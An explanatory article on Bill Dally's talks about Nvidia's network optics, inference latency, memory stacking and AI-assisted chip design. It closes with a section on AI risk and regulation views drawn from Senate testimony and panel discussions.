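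Optics arrived first in the scale-out network. In 2025, Nvidia announced co-packaged optics for its InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, but Huang said the technology was not yet reliable enough for GPUs, according to siliconindia's *Power-saving optical chip tech will need to wait for wider use*. A year earlier, he had dismissed optical links between GPUs as too power-hungry, according to an article excerpted by Climateer Investing (2026). Dally's figures since 2019 had suggested that optical links need not use too much power, but they were targets for co-packaged links, and Huang was presumably thinking of the plug-in optical modules then on sale.

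At GTC 2026, Nvidia announced optical NVLink for two future systems. Each Rubin rack still uses about 5,000 copper cables. Nvidia plans to join eight racks of Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, into a group of 576 GPUs, with optical links between the racks. The following generation, Feynman, would connect 1,152 GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to build the 576-GPU system only in small numbers, for testing.

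Analysts disagree about how far optics will replace copper in Feynman. Huang told financial analysts that the 1,152-GPU system would be "all CPO", meaning co-packaged optics throughout. Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain inside each rack because optics are still expensive and hard to manufacture, though they say this could easily change. In *From Blackwell to Feynman*, Counterpoint Research expects optics on the GPU package itself, as in Dally's design, and a launch in 2028. In *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*, NAND Research counts more than $4.5 billion in Nvidia's optics investments and partnerships between March 2025 and May 2026.

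### Ten thousand tokens per second

Most of Dally's earlier network forecasts were about bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. In 2026 he put more emphasis on latency, the delay before the data arrives. AI agents and reasoning models have made reducing latency more urgent because they may produce a lot of text before a user gets an answer.

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input at once. The GPUs read each weight from memory and use it for thousands of tokens, so the limit is how fast they can do arithmetic. In the second, called decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPUs have to read all the weights again (or just the ones in use, in models that use only some of their weights at a time). With a single user,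 they use each weight for just one multiplication, so the arithmetic units mostly sit idle while the weights arrive from memory.

Operators usually get around this by serving users in batches, so that the GPUs read each weight once for the whole batch. This produces more tokens per GPU and makes each token cheaper, but every user waits longer. In Singapore, Dally showed this trade-off on a chart from an independent benchmark. Blackwell systems reached about 250 tokens per second for one user, and he hoped for 2,500 or 5,000.

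Dally had given higher numbers in March, when he told Jeff Dean at GTC 2026 that he could see "relatively big models" running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second, according to Computer Weekly. That figure depended on experimental routers, the circuits that pass data towards its destination. He made the Singapore remark while discussing the design of Nvidia's GPUs, so it may describe products closer to release. He gave no date for either target, and even the lowest figure is ten times Blackwell's speed.

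A simple example shows why Dally cares so much about routers. If a model has 100 layers and its GPUs exchange results twice per layer, each token needs 200 exchanges, one after another. The example assumes that the GPUs do nothing else during an exchange. At 10,000 tokens per second, each token has 100 microseconds. If an exchange takes 500 nanoseconds, the exchanges use all of that time and leave none for memory or arithmetic. At 50 nanoseconds each, they take 10 microseconds, or a tenth of the time. At Blackwell's 250 tokens per second, each token has 4,000 microseconds, so even the slower exchanges take only 2.5% of the time.

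Nvidia's experimental routers aim for a delay of less than 50 nanoseconds. They run at 200 gigabits per second instead of 400, because very fast signals arrive so distorted that the receiver has to reconstruct them and correct errors. Error correction is slow partly because the receiver must collect a whole block of data before checking it. A slower signal arrives clean enough to avoid most of this work. Messages take longer to send at the lower speed, but they are short. A 16-kilobyte message split over 36 lanes takes about 9 nanoseconds at 400 gigabits per second per lane and 18 at 200, so the slower speed adds about 9 nanoseconds, which is worthwhile if it saves hundreds at the receiver.

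Static scheduling can remove more of the delay. In an ordinary network, a router reads the address on each message, and if two messages need the same exit, it makes one of them wait. With a static schedule, software works out in advance when every piece of data will move, so the routers make no decisions and messages don't have to queue. The chip company Groq built its processors around this idea. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. Less than four months after the deal became public, Nvidia presented a rack of 256 Groq chips at GTC 2026.

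Groq's chips also avoid slow memory. Each has 500 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast memory that takes up a lot of chip space. A full rack has 128 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need about eight racks. Patel and colleagues consider Groq's chips alone too expensive for serving many users. Nvidia therefore pairs them with GPUs. The GPUs keep track of each user's text, which takes a lot of memory, and the Groq chips do most of the remaining matrix multiplications.

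Faster routers don't reduce the delay caused by distance. Light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in glass fibre, so a 100-metre link adds 500 nanoseconds, as much as the slow exchanges in the example. The spread-out machine that Dally sketched in 2022 would be too slow for this kind of inference. GPUs that work on the same token have to stay close together, even if the links between them are optical.

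Memory bandwidth would be a problem even with perfect communication. Suppose that each token needs 100 billion weights in NVFP4, at 4.5 bits each, or 56 gigabytes in total. Dally puts the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU at 10 terabytes per second, so a single GPU could produce at most 180 tokens per second for one user. If 72 GPUs divided the reading perfectly, reading the weights would still take 78 of the 100 microseconds.

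One way to need fewer passes through the model is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Patel and colleagues say this usually yields 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass, which is far less than the 40-fold increase needed to get from Blackwell's 250 tokens per second to Dally's 10,000.

### Memory on top of the GPU

Reading all those weights also takes a lot of energy. At GTC 2026, Dally's advice for saving energy was "Don't move the data." He said that one multiply-add in NVFP4 uses 10 femtojoules and that fetching the data from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much.

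In Singapore, Dally gave a rule of thumb for older chips. Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory next to the arithmetic units takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50, and reading it from off the chip takes roughly ten times that. The large on-chip memory consists of many small ones, so sending the address out and bringing the number back takes 45 of the 50 picojoules, while reading the memory cell itself takes almost no energy.

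Batching spreads much of this energy across users. If 1,000 users share each weight that the GPU fetches, the fetch takes about as much energy as the arithmetic. With one user, memory takes nearly all the energy. In the example above, if fetching each weight takes 10 picojoules, a token takes one joule, and 10,000 tokens per second would need 10 kilowatts for memory alone, compared with about 10 watts for the arithmetic.

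Dally proposes stacking the GPU's main memory directly on top of the GPU. This memory is DRAM, which holds far more data than SRAM in the same space. Today it sits beside the GPU, and most of the energy used to read it goes to moving bits sideways to the GPU's connections. Stacking them would greatly shorten that distance. Dally said this would give ten times the bandwidth for the same power, which implies a tenth of the energy per bit. In the example, reading the weights would then take 8 microseconds per token instead of 78, and serving the user would take one kilowatt instead of 10.

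Heat is the obvious difficulty. A B200 can use about 1,000 watts, and a layer of memory on top would sit between the GPU and its cooling. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away faster at high temperatures, so hot memory has to be refreshed more often, which uses energy and time. Capacity is also limited, because the memory has to fit within the GPU's area, and adding more layers makes the stack harder to cool. Manufacturers also have to bond the chips without damaging either one, since a bad bond can waste an expensive GPU as well as the memory.

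Nvidia may try the idea on a Groq chip first. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to bond DRAM from the memory maker SK Hynix to the LP40, a future Groq processor it is designing alongside Feynman. They expect this memory to be only slightly slower than SRAM.

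## What do the talks say about where AI is heading and what risks it brings?

The chips described so far take years to design, and Dally's laboratory is trying to shorten that work with AI. This was the main subject of his 2022 GTC talk, and he returned to it in his March 2026 conversation with Jeff Dean.

### AI that designs chips

Current loses voltage as it flows through a chip's thin wires, and circuits that receive too little voltage run slowly or fail. Designers therefore map the voltage across a new layout, make changes and map it again. According to Tom's Hardware, Dally said in 2022 that conventional software takes about three hours to make each map, while Nvidia's AI tool takes three seconds and is 94% accurate. That is accurate enough to compare many versions of a layout, though designers would presumably still want the slow calculation before manufacturing. Another tool estimates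 parasitics, the unwanted electrical effects of a circuit's wiring, to within 10%. Without it, engineers learn these effects only after someone has drawn the layout.

NVCell goes further and draws the layouts of standard cells itself. These are the small reusable blocks, such as logic gates and memory latches, from which engineers assemble much of a chip. Each new manufacturing process has its own rules for things like wire spacing, so Nvidia has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 cells whenever it adopts one. At GTC 2026, Dally said this used to take eight people about ten months. NVCell does it overnight on a single GPU, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

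The tool works in two stages. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines its best attempts, proposes layouts, and a second program corrects them one small change at a time. Nvidia trains the second program by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It earns a reward for every rule violation it clears and receives a small penalty for every step, so shorter solutions score higher. If the reward were 1 and the penalty 0.01, for example, clearing ten violations would score 9.8 in 20 steps and 9 in 100 steps. Without the penalty, both would score 10. An automatic rule checker finds the violations, so no engineer has to grade the program's work.

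According to the same article, the finished cells match or beat human designs in area, power and speed. Dally's claim was more limited in 2022, when he said the tool had completed 92% of a cell library without breaking any design or electrical rules. In a library of 3,000 cells, that would leave 240 for people to finish. Accounts of the 2026 talk don't mention any unfinished cells, so either the tool has improved or Dally left this out.

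PrefixRL, another reinforcement learning system, designs arithmetic circuits such as adders. When a circuit adds two binary numbers, the carry into each column depends on all the columns to its right. Computing the carries one at a time is slow, so fast adders combine columns in groups, which can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. PrefixRL earns rewards for circuits that are fast enough and use little area and power. Dally called the results "bizarre" and said they were 20–30% better than human designs. Nvidia's published example, a 64-bit adder from 2022, uses 25% less area than an equivalent from standard commercial design software. That is in the middle of Dally's range, but the comparison is with software, not a human designer's work. Adders are also only a small part of a GPU.

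ChipNeMo is a language model for Nvidia's own engineers. The company made it by further training the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on internal documents, including the design code for every GPU it has made. Junior engineers can ask it how part of a chip works instead of interrupting a senior designer. It also writes short pieces of code in specialised chip-design languages and summarises bug reports. In a 2023 paper, Nvidia's researchers found that it matched or beat a general model five times its size on a range of design tasks. General models have improved so much since then that a company starting today might not need to train its own.

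These tools cover a small part of the work. According to the summary of Dally's talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* in Singapore, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. NVCell saves eight people ten months of work, or about 0.2% of that total. It does so only when Nvidia changes its manufacturing process. The time saved may matter more, since anyone who needs the new cells would otherwise wait ten months. The longest stage is verification, in which engineers confirm that a finished design behaves as intended, and Dally's team is still working on ways to shorten it.

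Dally told Dean that he would love to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days and come back to find it finished. Computer Weekly reported that he admitted this was a long way off. He expects a master agent to eventually direct specialised agents, which would negotiate the design much as engineers do in meetings today.

AI can already design much simpler processors. In April 2026, the startup Verkoran described a system of AI agents that had designed a complete processor from a 219-word specification. Verkoran had not manufactured the processor, but in simulation it ran at 1.48 gigahertz, which makes it roughly equal to an Intel Celeron from 2011.

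In July, Tim Costa, who runs computational engineering at Nvidia, told journalists that traditional design methods could no longer keep pace with the complexity of chips, according to *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026). The company was expanding its toolkit for building engineering agents and using its Vera processor to help design Rosa, Vera's successor, which is due in 2028. In early tests, Vera ran design software from Synopsys and Cadence 1.5 times as fast as competing AMD systems. These tests measured processor speed and do not show how well the agents can design.

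### AI that trains its successor

Dally also asked Dean how close the industry was to a model that could run experiments, select data and train the next version of itself. Dean answered that it was "not quite there yet", but that researchers could already describe an area of research, such as new methods of distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), in ordinary language and have a model run the experiments. Dean thought models would have to learn more efficiently to go further. A model might act in some environment or make predictions about it, and then go back to learning, instead of training on the whole internet at once.

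Dean gave that answer in March 2026, and it may already be out of date. Nvidia has a slower version of the same loop in chip design. It uses its GPUs to train tools that help design the next GPUs, though people still direct every round.

Dean expects ordinary software to change as well. A programmer hardly notices how long a compiler takes to start, but the delay adds up for an agent that works far faster and starts the compiler repeatedly. He said business software would also have to let agents work directly on spreadsheets and documents.

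### Designing for models that don't exist yet

Rosa's designers are working about two years ahead of its launch, and nobody knows what AI models will need by then, so some guesswork is unavoidable. Dally explained in Singapore that the designers of any chip have to decide how much of it to devote to arithmetic and how much to moving data in and out of memory. They have to make similar decisions about the amount of memory and the links between chips. If a model needs these resources in different proportions, part of the chip sits idle.

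Blackwell can read about 18 trillion 4-bit weights per second from memory and do about 5,000 trillion multiply-adds per second, not counting the gain from sparsity, according to its published figures. To keep both the memory and the arithmetic units fully busy, the chip has to use each weight for about 280 tokens at a time. The arithmetic units are partly idle if there are fewer tokens, and the memory is partly idle if there are more.

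Dally tries to avoid restrictions in chip designs that bring no benefit. His examples were a chip that could only multiply matrices of one size and a chip with a particular method of attention built into its circuits. (Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the others.) He prefers improvements that help almost every model, such as faster matrix multiplication. Nvidia also builds its own models, the Nemotron family, which should give its engineers some early knowledge of what others will need.

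His example of a surprise was DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that many of its layers contain many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Dally said Google had worked with this idea for eight or ten years, but few very large language models had used it. V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for each token, so it needs enough memory for a huge model but only does the arithmetic of a much smaller one. It also compresses the data that attention keeps about earlier tokens, which saves memory and, according to Dally, quite a lot of arithmetic. A chip with an older form of attention wired in could not have used this compression.

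Nvidia has some influence over the models it is trying to predict. An audience member in Singapore pointed out that researchers tend to develop methods that suit the GPUs they have. Dally called this "a very good thing", and when asked whether there was a way to break the pattern, he replied, "Why would we want to?" Breaking it might help because a good method that needs different hardware may otherwise never be properly tested. Nvidia's guesses about future models would then seem more accurate than they were.

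For the long term, Dally imagines a GPU with a configurable part. A compiler would decide which pieces of a program to run on the ordinary circuits and would configure custom circuits for the rest. Designers could then leave some of their guesses until after the chip was built, but he said Nvidia had a long way to go.

### Demand and energy

The move to agents is the change that concerns Dally most at present. He described teams of agents, each with its own role, memory and tools, that might work on a single request for a day. Such a request takes far more computing than a question to a chatbot. Good tools can matter more than a good model. For calculations, he would rather have a "dumb" language model with a calculator than a smart one without.

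Dally expects demand to keep growing even as models become more efficient, because cheaper AI makes new uses affordable. At a Financial Times event in London in November 2025, he estimated that AI had reached "maybe one percent" of its eventual demand and said there was no bubble, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. The Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush*, published in September 2026, describes an event at which he called demand "insatiable." He said many supercomputer startups in the 1990s had counted on markets that never fully appeared, whereas AI was already creating value across industries.

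He didn't explain how he arrived at 1%. Yann LeCun, on the same panel in London, agreed that useful applications would justify the spending. But LeCun saw a bubble in the idea that today's language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

A shortage of energy may limit AI's growth before a lack of demand does. The museum's audience overwhelmingly chose energy as the biggest bottleneck for AI, and Dally and his fellow speaker, Norm Jouppi of Google, largely agreed. Dally said companies have to balance land, power and building capacity, and that demand for generating equipment has surged.

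Three years earlier, he had emphasised the energy that AI could save. In his statement to the US Senate, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), he wrote that AI simulations of weather and climate were up to 100,000 times more efficient than conventional ones. Savings like this depend on AI replacing a calculation that uses more energy, but much of what chatbots and agents do is computing that nobody did before.

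### Effects and dangers

Dally says little about safety at GTC. In accounts of his 2025 conversation with LeCun, the remarks about danger are LeCun's.

Most of that conversation was about LeCun's view that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, but the physical world is continuous and full of details that nobody can predict. A model that has to predict every pixel of a video wastes its capacity on details like the faces of people who haven't come into view yet. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns video into an abstract summary and predicts only the summary of what comes next. A machine could then plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best action. LeCun expected this to work on a small scale within three to five years, and thought human-level AI might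 follow within a decade or so, according to *Meta's AI Boss Just Called LLMs 'Simplistic'*.

He also argued that text alone could never be enough. A person would need 400,000 years to read the training text of a large language model, yet a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight in 16,000 hours. He called systems that reason by generating many sequences of tokens and picking the best "completely hopeless" for anything long. By 2026, however, Dally was describing a similar approach, in which models explore a tree of possible thoughts and discard the weaker branches, as part of a trend in AI.

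LeCun was relaxed about misuse. He said Meta had not seen a big increase in harmful AI-generated content on its social networks. That evidence came from one company, at a time when convincing fakes were harder to make than they are now. He said the remedy for misuse was "just better AI", with common sense and the ability to judge its own reliability. He expected people to manage a staff of super-intelligent virtual assistants. He also expected advanced AI to come gradually, from many groups around the world, and BlockTempo reports him saying that there would be no single event in which it destroyed humanity.

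Dally stated his views on risk most clearly in his Senate testimony of September 2023, where he wrote that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". He argued that an AI is a program that turns inputs into outputs and can affect only what people connect to those outputs, so a system that answers questions about flying cannot take over an aircraft. He told the senators that where an AI could cause grave harm, a human should stand between its output and the action. His spoken answers are in the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

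Dally's written statement is not entirely consistent. He warned that the largest future models might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities", but he also wrote that an AI "can do only what we train it to do". If the warning is right, safety depends heavily on the human check. That check was easier to rely on with the chatbots of 2023 than with the agents he described in 2026, which use tools and work for a day while the user is away. People still decide what to connect agents to, but approving every step would take away much of the speed that makes agents useful, so users have a strong incentive to skip it.

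Dally wanted to regulate how people use AI, with stricter rules for a medical system than for one that controls a building's temperature. He thought regulating the creation of models would be hard, because developers can train them anywhere and even a very large one fits on a USB drive. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified beside him and also wanted licences for the most advanced models. Dally's written statement said that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" need licences, but when he spoke, he said that they "could" need them, and only "when necessary".

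He also argued that no country or company controls a "chokepoint" for AI. If customers couldn't buy American chips, they would buy others, programmers would write software for those, and the United States would lose its lead. This may be true, but it also suits a company that wants to sell chips abroad. Smith accepted that the issue was complicated and replied that a company should have clear principles about the use of its technology, even if this loses it some business.

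Dally was more specific than LeCun about deepfakes. He proposed that cameras and recorders sign what they capture, so that anyone could check it was genuine, and that AI-generated material carry a label. He opposed a ban because he regards such material as speech. On the day of the hearing, Nvidia endorsed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. According to Nvidia, these included testing products before release and protecting models against cyberattacks and insiders.

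In London two years later, the panel's host asked when machines would match human intelligence. Dally called this the wrong question. "Our goal is to augment humans," he said, leaving people to be creative and empathetic, which he wasn't sure AI would ever manage. The next speaker disagreed and saw no reason why machines could not eventually do almost everything people can. Fei-Fei Li, Dally's guest at GTC in 2024, told the panel that AI would affect every person and every kind of business, so she had returned to Stanford to co-found an institute that puts human values at the centre of the technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he had changed the direction of his research after ChatGPT appeared because he feared machines with goals that people don't control. Dally's answer described what Nvidia wants AI to do, so it doesn't really address Bengio's concern.

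Dally has become less optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In 2023, he told the Senate that AI would make programmers more productive and ease a shortage of workers. In Singapore, he said he expected agents to take over entry-level programming jobs and encouraged students to study hardware instead. At the Computer History Museum, he said that deciding what to build was becoming more important than working out every detail by hand. His laboratory is automating parts of hardware design too, but a new GPU still takes 3,000 person-years, so there is plenty of work left for students who go into hardware.
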